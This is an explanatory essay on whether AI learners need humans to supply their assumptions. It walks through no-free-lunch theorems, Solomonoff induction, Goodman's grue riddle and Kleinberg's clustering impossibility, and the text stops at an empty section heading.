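# Whether AI systems need humans to specify the patterns worth finding

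## The claim and the choices it refers to

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a program finds a pattern in examples and applies it to new cases. Older programs followed rules that people wrote by hand. Any finite set of examples fits endlessly many patterns, so the program needs some other basis for choosing one. So far people have mostly supplied that basis through the examples they collect, the programs they build and the results they keep. The dispute over whether people must supply it, and whether AI would then have a permanent limit, involves mathematics, engineering and philosophy.

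Jesse Dunietz, then a doctoral student in computer science at Carnegie Mellon University, argued for the human role in specifying patterns in *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning*, a September 2016 article in the magazine Nautilus. He began with a puzzle his aunt had emailed to her colleagues: if 1 and 4 give 5, 2 and 5 give 12, and 3 and 6 give 21, what do 8 and 11 give?

Write x and y for the two numbers on a line and p for the answer on the line before, with p = 0 on the first line. Dunietz gave three rules that fit:

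| Rule | 1 and 4 | 2 and 5 | 3 and 6 | 8 and 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x(y + 1) | 1 × 5 = 5 | 2 × 6 = 12 | 3 × 7 = 21 | 8 × 12 = 96 |
| p + x + y | 0 + 1 + 4 = 5 | 5 + 2 + 5 = 12 | 12 + 3 + 6 = 21 | 21 + 8 + 11 = 40 |
| xy + (p + 3)/5, rounded | 4.6, so 5 | 11.6, so 12 | 21 | 92.8, so 93 |

HuffPost's *A maths puzzle is boggling minds around the world* (2017) also offered 201, which comes from adding the two numbers in the ordinary way and then writing the sums in bases six, five, four and three. Finding another rule takes no ingenuity. Adding c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3) to x(y + 1), where c is any number, gives a rule that fits every given line, because the extra term is zero when x is 1, 2 or 3. At x = 8 the term adds 210c, so c = 2/105 makes the answer 100, and some value of c will produce any other answer.

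People favor some of these rules over others. Khovanova's *Another Weird Test Question* describes a version she found on Facebook that ends with 5 and 8, where commenters split between 34 and 45. Those answers again come from the running total (21 + 5 + 8) and x(y + 1). Khovanova first thought of a different answer.

Dunietz argued that a computer has no such intuitions, so an engineer has to narrow down the possible patterns. "Even when machines teach themselves, the preferred patterns are chosen by humans," he wrote in Nautilus. His example was facial recognition, where an engineer must choose whether the software infers if/then rules or treats each feature of a face as evidence for or against each person, and whether it uses single pixels or sharp edges between light and dark. Neural networks, which consist of layers of small calculating units, learn many such features on their own, but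 somebody still had to decide how many units and layers to use and how to connect them.

Dunietz was describing the field in 2016, and parts of his description are out of date. He observed that a network that was great at recognising faces was inept at translation, so people had to do new design work for new problems. Single models can now both translate text and describe photographs. His general claim may still hold without that example, or it may have been true only of that stage of engineering.

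### The terms

Training adjusts a program's internal numbers to raise or lower a measured quantity, called the *objective*. For a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature, the objective could be the average miss in degrees. A common alternative is the mean of the squared errors, which *Decoding non-invasive brain activity with novel deep-learning approaches* (2025) gives as its example. After squaring, one miss of four degrees weighs as much as sixteen misses of one degree, so training on squares favours forecasts with many small misses over forecasts with a few large ones. Choosing between the two objectives therefore means taking a view on what a good forecast is.

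An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one pattern to another when both fit the data seen so far. Someone whose bus came at 8:14 on Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday expects it at 8:14 on Thursday, although "8:14 through Wednesday, 9:30 from then on" fits those three mornings just as well. Bias in this sense does not mean prejudice. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who defines a bias as any basis for choosing a generalization besides its agreement with the training examples. Knowledge of the subject and a preference for simplicity both count.

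Such a bias can forbid patterns outright or merely make them expensive. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues for making them expensive and shows how with a curve-fitting example. Let the program fit a set of points with the sum w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + …, up to some very high power of x, and let training minimise

misfit to the data + the sum over j of γʲwⱼ², with γ greater than 1.

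Each higher power of x then carries a larger penalty than the one before. If the points lie on a straight line, countless settings of the w's pass through all of them, but the straight line has the smallest penalty, so it scores best. If the points follow a curve, the better fit outweighs the penalty for the higher powers. The person who wrote the penalty chose only a preference for low powers, and the line followed from that preference and the data.

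Sometimes nobody explicitly wrote the preference in. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses models that fit their training data perfectly and still predict new cases well. Many other perfect fits predict badly, so some bias must favour the ones that predict well. In deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, the designers of the learning algorithm did not explicitly include that bias, and theorists have had to identify it afterwards, for instance as a preference for smooth functions. This is a problem for Dunietz's sentence because, although people made the algorithm, "chosen by humans" is a strange description of a preference they had to discover.

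*Supervised learning* uses examples that come with the right answers. The usual example, which Rothschild (2026) also uses in *The New Associationism*, is a set of images that people have labelled "cat" or "non-cat". *Unsupervised learning* looks for structure in data without those answers. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares it to a child with a box of variously shaped blocks and no instructions. *Self-supervised learning* is unsupervised learning in which the system learns to predict or match a hidden part of the data, such as a missing word in a sentence.

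Feldkamp (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation*, places this last method between supervised and unsupervised learning, while Rothschild counts it as supervised because the hidden word serves as a label, even though no person attached it. The classification matters little, but Rothschild also makes the more useful observation that somebody had to think of the exercise. Image generators, for example, learn by predicting the noise that engineers have mixed into a picture, and it was not obvious beforehand that this would teach a network to draw. People contribute the exercise instead of the answers, so the method does not obviously remove the human contribution.

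### Five places to choose, in one pile of photographs

People can influence which patterns an AI system finds by choosing the data, how to encode them, the architecture and learning algorithm, the objective, and which results to select. Sorting photographs into groups, a standard unsupervised task, involves all five choices.

One choice is which data to collect. Kwon, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Image Clustering Conditioned on Text Criteria*, used 9,532 photographs from an existing collection of people performing actions such as phoning, reading or playing the violin. No program could discover the difference between portraits and landscapes in that collection, because its makers didn't gather landscapes. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) argues more generally that nobody can measure everything, so any available data already reflect many decisions,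 though it grants that weather and astronomical data are less contested than social data. According to *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a small group typically decides how to collect and select the data without consulting anyone else.

The choice of encoding is easy to overlook, but it can greatly affect which patterns a program finds. In *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2024) built a program that looks for ways to group a photo collection. They gave it the same photographs as written captions, as ten one-word tags per picture, and as grids of 64 pictures at a time, then counted how many of the groupings listed by human annotators the program also proposed. On the longer lists, the program found 32.2 percentage points more of the groupings with captions than with tags, the second-best form. Tags leave out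 much of the context that captions keep, so the program can't use that context to group the photographs.

People also make choices when they design the learner. A convolutional network, long the standard design for images, applies the same small filter at every position in the picture, so it detects a shape in the left corner just as it would in the right. It doesn't need examples to learn this, because the engineer who chose the design assumed that position mostly doesn't matter. That assumption suits holiday photos better than maps.

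The training objective can affect how a model sorts its inputs even when it specifies no groups. In contrastive learning, one of the self-supervised methods in *Bridging Brain with Foundation Models through Self-Supervised Learning* (2025), a model compares altered copies of its inputs. For photographs, the usual objective rewards the model for giving similar codes to two altered copies of the same picture. If the engineer makes those copies by shifting the colours, the model scores better by ignoring colour, so it will later be poor at sorting by colour.

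The last choice is which results to accept. In Kwon and colleagues' method, a user types a criterion, inspects the resulting groups and edits the wording until the groups look right. In one test, on 160 photographs of people at work, the first attempt at sorting by occupation tended to put male craftsmen among the labourers. After the researchers added an instruction to disregard gender, the gender imbalance in the craftsman group fell from 27.2% to 4.4%. They note that users of older methods did much the same by adjusting numerical settings.

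Their main experiment shows how much these choices can affect the result. Kwon and colleagues sorted the same 9,532 photographs by action, by location and by mood, and compared the groups with human labels (for location and mood, labels on a random sample of 1,000). Their program agreed with the labels 77%, 82% and 79% of the time. SCAN, an earlier unsupervised method that takes no instructions, agreed 40%, 36% and 25% of the time. On another image set, where the labels named the object in the picture, SCAN scored 98.9% and the new method 98.7%. So SCAN can find groups, but they tend to be kinds of object. Kwon and colleagues say this is "likely" due to the network's inductive biases, the objective, the altered copies and the way the method extracts features. They are right to hedge, since they did not test these causes one by one. The gap in scores is also partly due to the large pretrained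 models in their own program, which SCAN lacked.

The program that Liu and colleagues built is a harder case for Dunietz. It takes a folder of photographs and proposes the criteria for grouping them itself, "without requiring any human input". One language-and-vision model writes a caption for each picture, and a language model reads all the captions and suggests ways to group them. The researchers ran it on portraits that two image generators had produced for nine occupations. Among other things, the program found that one generator tended to give chief executives grey hair and the other dark hair, though nobody had told it to look at hair.

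People were still involved. The researchers wrote the prompts, and the language model had learned from human writing what sorts of groupings people care about. It also had instructions to discard "noise" criteria, such as high resolution, which an archivist might well want. Human lists were the standard for judging which version of the program worked best. But the human input was general and came early, and the specific pattern came from the machine. Whether people still chose the preferred patterns depends on how broadly "choosing" is defined.

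*Systemizing Multiplicity* (2025) distinguishes choices that developers make intentionally, to steer what the model does, from those they make by convention and those they make arbitrarily, without knowing how they will affect the result. The random numbers from which training starts are an example of an arbitrary choice. Most choices are a mix of all three kinds. Only the intentional part looks like specifying a pattern, and that part may be small. Matching an architecture or training method to a dataset still relies largely on trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026). An engineer who tries ten designs and keeps the one with the best score has chosen how to score them, but may have no opinion about which patterns are worth finding.

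*Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) takes the opposite view, that the human perspective mostly shapes these systems, even in automated science, because people make the design and training choices. This seems right as a description of current practice. It doesn't follow that these people know which patterns their choices favour, or that only people could make the choices.

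### Three claims in one

Dunietz's sentence is easy to hear as one big claim about the limits of machines. It is better to take it as three, which can be true or false separately:

1. Every learner needs assumptions, and a criterion for what counts as a good result.
2. The assumptions and the criterion must come from people.
3. This dependence limits AI capability permanently.

Mathematics can largely settle whether learners need assumptions, because a proof can cover every possible learner, including those nobody has built. The number puzzle is a simple version of the argument, and Dunietz also appealed to the full version, the "no free lunch" theorems of the computer scientist David Wolpert. Such proofs do not establish where the assumptions come from.

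A single system that arrived at good assumptions without engineers would disprove the claim that such assumptions must come from people, whereas a thousand projects in which engineers chose the objective would show only what engineers do. The most telling experiments are therefore those in which researchers remove something people supplied (the answers, the built-in structure, the fixed goal) and see what the system still learns. Researchers can also measure whether trained models built by different teams end up with similar internal descriptions of the same data, which would suggest that the data determined more of the result than the designers did.

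A defender of the human role can always find a person further back, someone who wrote the search program or at least switched on the computer. If that is enough to make the claim true, no experiment could count against it, and we learn nothing about AI from it. The version worth testing is that a person has to know, or be able to state, which patterns are worth finding. This version is partly conceptual, so assessing it also requires philosophers' arguments, including the one over whether evolution is a counterexample.

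Permanence is the hardest to establish. Failures of present systems can show that a limit exists now, but only a proof or a very good argument could show that it will never lift. Experiments can undermine the claim by showing that capability rises as the human contribution shrinks. Permanence also does not follow from the need for human assumptions. Suppose people had to supply only one very general preference, such as for simple explanations, and only once. Machines would still depend on people, but meeting that need would take almost no effort. Dunietz's own position was weaker than his title. He forecast in Nautilus that people would be teaching machines to teach themselves "for many years to come", and he allowed that a single algorithm might eventually master all of visual pattern recognition.

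## Proofs about prediction: why every learner needs assumptions

The basic proof that learners need assumptions is a counting argument. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) illustrate it with bowls of oatmeal in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*. Each bowl is hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of bowl. Each kind is either always tasty or never tasty, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules for which kinds are tasty. Suppose someone has tried every kind except the two that are hot and bright, and disliked all six. Four of the 256 rules fit these results, one for each way of labelling the two untried kinds as tasty or not.

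Mitchell made the general argument in a 1980 report, *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*. A learner that excludes nothing in advance keeps every rule that fits the examples and looks for what those rules have in common. For any untried bowl, each remaining rule can be paired with one that differs only in its label for that bowl. Both rules fit the examples, because none of the examples involved that bowl, so exactly half of the remaining rules label it tasty. More examples leave fewer rules, but those rules still split evenly on any untried bowl, so a learner without any bias can only repeat what it has already seen.

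Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem covers learners that have a bias and therefore guess the labels of the last two bowls. The table shows how many of the two labels a learner gets right with each of two different guesses, under each of the four remaining rules.

| The truth about the last two bowls | Guess: neither is tasty | Guess: only the reeking one is tasty |
|---|---|---|
| Neither is tasty | 2 | 1 |
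| Only the reeking one is tasty | 1 | 2 |
| Only the other one is tasty | 1 | 0 |
| Both are tasty | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 1 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The other two guesses also average one out of two. So every learner averages 50% across the four cases, whether it expects the next bowl of oatmeal to be bad or delicious after six bad ones. Any other labels for the first six bowls would also leave four rules, so the average over all 256 rules is 50%. Sterkenburg and Grünwald do a similar count for predictions over three mornings in a row. There are 8 possible histories and 128 ways of predicting each morning from the mornings before it. Each of the 128 gets all three mornings right in exactly one history and all three wrong in exactly one.

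Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, proved a general version for cases outside the training data, using measures of error such as the share of wrong answers. Loosely speaking, for any two algorithms, each does better than the other on equally many possible truths. His example was cross-validation, a standard way of choosing between methods, which holds back part of the data, tests how well each method predicts it, and keeps the best. By Wolpert's count, anti-cross-validation, which keeps the worst, does better than cross-validation on as many possible truths as it does worse.

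### What the average assumes

Counting all 256 rules equally amounts to assuming that a separate coin flip decided the taste of each kind of bowl. Six coin flips carry no information about the seventh, so no learner does better than chance. Sterkenburg and Grünwald trace this criticism to a 1995 paper by Rao and colleagues, who described the uniform average as defining a universe where learning is impossible.

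Wolpert never claimed that all algorithms do equally well in practice, and he knew that a uniform average corresponds to a random world. But he argued that anyone who prefers another weighting of the problems has to justify it, and that for any two algorithms, as many of the possible weightings favour one as the other. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that this count again assumes uniformity, this time over weightings, and that this assumption needs justification just as much. They put the burden on whoever assumes the uniform distribution. That seems right, so the averaging theorem gives no reason to think that cross-validation and its opposite are equally good in the actual world.

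Other no-free-lunch theorems don't rely on an average. Whatever a learner would guess for the last two bowls, the truth could be the opposite. That learner would then get both wrong, while a learner that always gives the opposite answers would get both right. Sterkenburg and Grünwald state the general form: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other algorithm does well. In a textbook version that they cite, the learner sees at most half of the possible cases. There is then a problem on which its expected error is above 25%, although another learner would make no errors on that problem.

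In 1963 the philosopher Hilary Putnam applied the same trick to machines that predict the next digit in an endless series of 0s and 1s. For any such machine, there is a series that makes it wrong at every step, because each digit is the opposite of the machine's prediction. That series follows a definite rule, so somebody could build another machine that predicts it perfectly and also predicts everything the first machine could. There is therefore no best learning machine.

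*Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot 2020) shows that failures also vastly outnumber successes. Suppose success means predicting every digit correctly from some point on. The machine's predictions then give every digit after that point, so the machine and a finite opening stretch determine the whole series. There are only as many finite stretches as whole numbers, but there are far more infinite series, so any given machine fails on almost all of them. If both the machine and the series must be computable, this difference in number disappears, but Belot finds that successes are still rare in a more technical sense.

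These results establish that every learner has a bias that makes it fail on some problems another learner could solve, but not that it will ever encounter those problems. The weather doesn't depend on the forecast, although an opponent in a game may well choose moves based on what the other player predicts.

### The ugly duckling theorem

Judging similarity also requires assumptions, which matters for any program that sorts things into groups. Satosi Watanabe proved this in 1969 with what he called the theorem of the ugly duckling. Suppose a class is any selection from two swans, a duckling and a bicycle, including all four or none. Each object is either in or out, so there are 2⁴ = 16 classes.

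Both swans appear together in 2 × 2 = 4 classes, because the duckling can be in or out and so can the bicycle: the swans alone, the swans with the duckling, the swans with the bicycle, and all four objects. Every other pair, such as a swan and the bicycle, also shares four classes, because fixing two objects always leaves two free. With n objects, every pair shares 2ⁿ⁻² classes. If each class counts equally as a shared property, the two swans are no more alike than a swan and the bicycle.

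People avoid this result by not counting all classes equally. Being a bird matters to them, and being either the left-hand swan or the bicycle does not. A sorting program also needs to weight some properties above others, whether a programmer sets the weights or they follow from the way the data are encoded. The theorem doesn't determine the weights. (Programs that group unlabelled data face further impossibility results of their own.)

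### Random data and real data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that real problems do not resemble a random draw from all possible problems, which would limit what we can conclude about practice from Wolpert's average. They make the claim precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of a string x is the length of the shortest program, in a fixed programming language, that outputs x. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a thousand 9s in a row with a thousand random digits. A one-line loop can print the 9s, but a program that prints the random digits has to contain more or less all of them.

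Almost all strings are like the random digits, and the proof is again a matter of counting. Programs are themselves strings of bits. Fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ of them have n − k bits or less, and each outputs at most one string. But there are 2ⁿ strings of n bits. So if coin flips produce an n-bit string x,

P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2¹⁻ᵏ.

With k = 21, the right-hand side is 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million. So at most one string in a million has a program that saves 21 bits or more, even if the strings are a million bits long. Drawing uniformly from all possible labellings is the same as flipping a coin for each label, so Wolpert's average is almost entirely over labellings with no pattern to find. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove their own no-free-lunch theorem. If a large enough dataset has random labels, it is very likely that no classifier of limited size does noticeably better than guessing.

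To show that real labels are different, they used trained networks as compressors. If a network predicts the labels well, one can store the network plus some corrections instead of the labels. On most of the data tables they tried, and on two standard collections of small photographs, this took far less space than the raw labels, so those labels are almost certainly not random.

People collected and labelled these datasets because they expected to find something to predict, so the experiments show only that the problems people pose are compressible. The regularity of physics makes it plausible that any data a machine might come across would be compressible too, but these experiments don't test that.

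Compressible data help only a learner that favours simple patterns. To find out whether neural networks do, Goldblum and colleagues took tables on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, turned each column into a pixel, and trained a small convolutional network on the resulting pictures. The assumptions built into such a network suit photographs and are wrong for these pictures, where neighbouring pixels need have nothing to do with each other, but the network still predicted well. The researchers explain this with a bound. With probability at least 1 − δ,

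error on new cases ≤ error on training cases + √((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where K is the complexity of the fitted model in bits and n is the number of training examples. For a model of 1,000 bits and 100,000 examples, the last term is 5.9 percentage points at 99% confidence. In the experiments the bounds came fairly close to the measured errors, so the simplicity of the fitted models accounts for most of their success.

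The team also tested GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, on number sequences generated by short formulas. The formula (2 + i) × i, for example, gives 0, 3, 8, 15 as i counts up from 0. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it got longer, and this bias towards simple sequences was stronger in larger versions of the model. Because the bias could have come from GPT-3's training text, the researchers also had untrained copies of the older GPT-2, with random settings, produce strings of ten binary digits. Strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 came out exponentially more often than patternless ones, and training made this bias stronger.

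Both models are long obsolete, so these measurements are mainly of historical interest. The untrained networks still clearly showed a preference that nobody had set out to build in. But the ten-digit test measured only repetition, a narrow kind of simplicity. Goldblum and colleagues also point out that transformers, the network design behind both GPT models, do a limited amount of computation per input, so they can't carry out many algorithms that are short to write down. Simplicity for a network therefore overlaps only partly with simplicity in Kolmogorov's sense.

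Goldblum and colleagues argue that cross-validation can choose a method for each problem. They therefore reject the common argument that the no-free-lunch theorems require an expert to inspect the problem and make the choice. Suppose a program compares 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and keeps the best. They calculate that, with more than 99% probability, that model's error on new cases will be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on the held-back ones. The limit is this tight because the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of models. A near state-of-the-art image model of 2022 took 280 characters of code, so a search through short programs could in principle include it. That search would be hopelessly slow, and a person or another system would still have to supply the programming language, the held-back examples and the measure of error.

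### Solomonoff's universal prior

In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed a more extreme learner, which considers every pattern a computer can produce. Rathmanner and Hutter construct it roughly as follows.

1. Choose a universal machine, meaning a computer that can run any program, and write the programs as strings of bits.
2. Find every program whose output begins with the data x seen so far, leaving out those that merely add useless bits to a shorter one.
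3. Give each program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length. This is the chance of typing that program by flipping a coin for each bit.
4. Add up the weights to get M(x), the prior probability of x.
5. To predict the next digit, compare M for x followed by 0 with M for x followed by 1.

Complicated patterns start at a disadvantage, but data can overcome it. Suppose the data so far are 010101 and only two programs fit them. One has 5 bits and prints 01 forever. The other has 12 bits and prints 010101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/32 and 1/4096, a ratio of 128 to 1, so the predicted probability that the next digit is 0 is 128/129, or about 99.2%. If the next digit is 1 instead, the shorter program no longer fits and only the longer one remains.

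If a program of K bits generates the series, this method's total error is limited, even over an infinite series. The error at each step is one minus the probability that the method gave to the digit that actually came, and these errors add up to at most K ln 2. For a 100-bit program the limit is about 69, so the predictions must eventually become almost perfect. A similar guarantee holds when the source is random, as long as a program can calculate its probabilities.

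This doesn't contradict Putnam's proof that every machine fails on some computable series, because no machine can carry out Solomonoff's method. Calculating M(x) exactly would require knowing which of infinitely many programs ever output x, and a computer can only approximate it from below.

Rathmanner and Hutter note that nobody has to put in the preference for short programs by hand. If every program of some great length ℓ gets the same weight, a program that needs only p bits appears 2^(ℓ−p) times, once for each way of filling the unused space, so short programs get more weight in total. They regard this as a justification of Occam's razor, the advice to prefer simpler explanations. It may instead show that equal treatment isn't a neutral starting point, because choosing what to treat equally is already an assumption. When Wolpert treated all labellings equally, learning became impossible,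 but treating all programs equally makes it work about as well as it possibly could.

### Simple in which language?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle of 1954 is the classic objection to relying on simplicity. Call an object *grue* if it is green and someone examines it before 2031, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore fit the evidence equally well, but they imply different colors for the emeralds that miners will dig up in 2031.

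Green seems simpler than grue, whose definition needs a date, only if we start with the concepts green and blue. Let *bleen* mean blue if someone examines the object before the end of 2030 and green otherwise. People who had grown up with grue and bleen would define green as "grue if examined before the end of 2030, otherwise bleen", so green would seem the more complicated concept to them.

*Limitations*, a section of an online AI textbook, gives a version without dates or colours. Take three yes/no variables x, y and z. Let a be true when an odd number of them are true, b when exactly one of x and y is true, and c when exactly one of y and z is true. Both sets of variables describe the same eight situations. The pattern "an odd number of x, y and z are true" takes a big decision tree to express using x, y and z, but in the other vocabulary it is simply a. Similarly, "an odd number of a,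 b and c are true" is equivalent to y. Neither vocabulary is simpler in itself. The textbook treats this as a minor problem, because languages have evolved to be useful and people often choose representations that make learning easy. That is a fair answer, but it means that whoever encoded the data deserves some of the credit for a learner's success.

Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem in a milder form. A program written for one machine will run on another if one puts a translator in front of it. So for any two universal machines U and V,

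K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c,

where c is the length of the translator and doesn't depend on x. For a string of a billion bits, a translator of 10,000 bits hardly matters. For the three lines of the number puzzle it could decide everything, since it would be far longer than any of the competing rules.

The constant c has no general upper bound. Rathmanner and Hutter note that for any string, however complex, there is a universal machine on which its complexity is 1. They call this more of a "philosophical nuisance", because someone would have to rig the machine for that string, and they suggest counting a machine as natural if a short translator connects it to an agreed reference machine. But there is no agreed reference machine, and they admit that choosing the most natural one would be circular. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) makes the same objection, that such proposals only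 move the choice to the reference machine.

This is tolerable for prediction, because changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. It is a more serious problem for an agent that chooses actions, as Leike and Hutter showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that predicts with Solomonoff's method and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Suppose its prior gives a lot of weight to the hypothesis that opening a certain door would end all future reward. The agent never opens the door, so it never collects the evidence that would correct the prior. A predictor doesn't get stuck this way, because it sees the next digit whatever it predicted. Leike and Hutter constructed priors that make AIXI misbehave drastically. They also showed that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard formal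 measure of intelligence if the measure uses a different universal machine from AIXI's.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the problem and notes that better exploration, such as Thompson sampling, can ease it. An agent that uses Thompson sampling picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as if it were true, so it eventually tries the door. Thompson sampling is a general rule for gathering evidence, so a designer can build it in without knowing what is behind the door.

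### Learners with limited computing power

Kolmogorov complexity also ignores the work it takes to find a pattern. A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks like noise. The output is very simple by Kolmogorov's measure, but a learner with realistic computing time can't find the pattern in it. The measure can also understate how much a learner gains from data. The rules of chess fit on a page, and a program could in principle work out perfect play from them. A million perfect games would therefore add almost nothing to the rules in Kolmogorov's sense, although any actual player would learn a great deal from those games.

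*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure called *epiplexity*, the amount of structure in data that an observer with limited computation can learn. It excludes whatever looks random to that observer. Standard information theory implies that a fixed calculation can't add information to data and that the order of the data doesn't affect how much information they contain. Neither claim fits what happens when learners with limited computation train. The paper offers practical ways to estimate epiplexity and reports that the estimates track how well models later do on other tasks.

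If that holds up, people could use a formula for part of the job of choosing training data, which they have mostly done by judgment and trial and error. The formula would favour data with a lot of learnable structure, but that structure might not be worth learning. For example, a huge archive of games from a pointless invented board game might also score well.

### Assumptions as a second input

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the no-free-lunch theorems seem so threatening partly because they rest on a misleading picture of learning algorithms. The theorems treat an algorithm as a function with one input, the data. Many standard methods also take a model, which is a set of patterns to consider, sometimes with a probability for each. Bayesian learning, for example, has no defined output without a prior. We can reasonably expect such a method to do well only relative to the model it is given.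 Mathematicians have proved many guarantees of this kind, and in this sense cross-validation is better than anti-cross-validation.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald's argument draws on the philosopher Elliott Sober's objection to David Hume, who held that all reasoning from experience relies on nature being uniform. Every such inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, just as everyone has a mother but not the same mother. Someone who predicts breakfast has to defend only a local assumption, for instance that smell matters more than colour. They concede that this doesn't settle the matter, because the support for a local assumption comes from earlier experience, which needed assumptions of its own, and so on.

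In their account of Bayesian learning, the user supplies the assumptions. A program could also supply them, by trying many models or reusing what worked on earlier problems. But the program and the learner together form a larger learner that goes from data to predictions, and the theorems apply to it too, so the program that chooses the assumptions still has a bias of its own.

These proofs treat a learner as a function, regardless of where its bias came from. An engineer, evolution or a random number generator (as in the untrained copies of GPT-2) could have produced the function, and its average over the four oatmeal cases would still be 50%. The average is also the same whether a machine or a person makes the guess. So if the theorems that Dunietz cited proved that machines must get their assumptions from people, they would also prove that people must get theirs from somebody else.

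## Proofs and tests on unlabelled data: why several patterns fit equally well

A forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, such as the next digit in a sequence, but a program that sorts unlabelled photographs has no outcome to check against. The no-free-lunch theorems concern predictions about cases the learner hasn't seen. With unlabelled data, several descriptions can fit equally well even after the learner has seen every case.

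### Clustering

Clustering means dividing items into groups using only the distances between them. In 2002 the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg proposed three conditions for a clustering method:

- *Scale invariance*: multiplying every distance by the same number leaves the groups unchanged.
- *Richness*: for every possible way of dividing the items, there are some distances that lead the method to it.
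- *Consistency*: the groups stay the same if items in the same group move closer together and items in different groups move further apart.

Kleinberg proved that no method meets all three conditions, though each sounds harmless. He illustrated the problem with single linkage, a method that starts with every item in its own group and keeps merging the two groups with the smallest gap between them. It needs a rule for when to stop. Suppose six fence posts stand at 0, 1, 5, 6, 10 and 11 yards. Every stopping rule in the table divides them into three pairs, but each rule breaks one condition.

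| Rule: stop when | Change | Result | Condition broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| three groups are left | any | always three groups | richness |
| the next gap is more than 2 | measure in feet: 0, 3, 15, 18, 30, 33 | six single posts | scale invariance |
| the next gap is more than a quarter of the longest distance | move the last pair to 40 and 41 | the first four posts, and the last two | consistency |

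No cleverer rule can help, and the proof is short.

1. Suppose a method meets all three conditions. By richness, some distances (call them D) make it put all six posts in one group, and other distances (call them E) make it return three pairs.
2. Shrink all the distances in E by the same factor until each is smaller than the corresponding distance in D. By scale invariance, the method still returns three pairs.
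3. But moving the members of the single group in D closer together produces exactly the same distances. By consistency, the method must return a single group, which contradicts step 2.

Forbidding the single group doesn't help, because Kleinberg proved more generally that a scale-invariant and consistent method cannot return both a grouping and a finer version of it.

Critics usually attack the consistency condition. The members of a group can move closer by very different amounts, so a loose group can turn into two tight clumps. Kuroda, Dreveton and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hierarchical Clustering Can Jointly Satisfy Richness, Consistency, and Scale Invariance* that a consistent method then has to keep the two clumps as one group.

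Ackerman and Ben-David, in *Measures of Clustering Quality* (2008), avoid the contradiction by applying the conditions to a score for groupings instead of to the method that picks one. Consistency then requires only that the score of a grouping doesn't get worse when its groups become tighter and further apart. One of their scores works as follows. Choose one post in each group as its centre. For every other post, divide the distance to the nearest centre by the distance to the second nearest, and take the average. Use the centres that make this average lowest. Lower is better, and the fence posts get these scores:

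| Grouping | Last pair at 10 and 11 | Last pair at 40 and 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Three pairs | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| First four posts, last two posts | 0.31 | 0.07 |

Moving the last pair away improves the score for the three-pair grouping, so the score is consistent in the new sense. But it improves the score for two groups even more, so a program that looks for the best score will now choose two groups, which seems sensible.

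In *Clustering Redemption*, Cohen-Addad, Kanade and Mallmann-Trenn (2018) proposed a stricter requirement, that the groups stay the same unless the best number of groups changes. For single linkage, the best number is the one at which the total length of the links holding the groups together falls by the largest factor. With the posts in their original places, the largest drop is from 7 to 3, when going from two groups to three, so the best number is three. After the move, the largest drop is from 41 to 7, when going from one group to two, so the best number becomes two. Single linkage meets all three conditions in this form. *An Axiomatic Definition of Hierarchical Clustering* (2024) notes in its review of such repairs that fixing the number of groups beforehand also works, if richness then covers only divisions into that many groups.

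Kuroda and colleagues let the method return groups within groups, so it can keep a loose group and also report the two clumps inside it. Versions of Kleinberg's conditions for such nested groups don't conflict. An uncountable infinity of methods satisfies them, and none of these methods finds all the groups that the others find. But any finite collection of them agrees on groups that are far enough apart. This is more informative than Kleinberg's theorem for the dispute over human choice, because it shows that very clear groups come out the same whichever of these methods the engineer picks, while doubtful groups depend on which method is picked.

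Those preferences could come from the purpose of the grouping. In *Clustering* (2012), von Luxburg, Williamson and Guyon argue that researchers should always study clustering in the context of its end use, and that looking for one method that is best for every subject is hopeless. A shop might group its customers by taste to plan its adverts and by address to plan its deliveries, and neither grouping is a mistake. This argument requires a purpose, but it need not belong to a person. For example, a program that groups pictures to store them in less space can measure how much space it saved.

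### Recovering hidden factors

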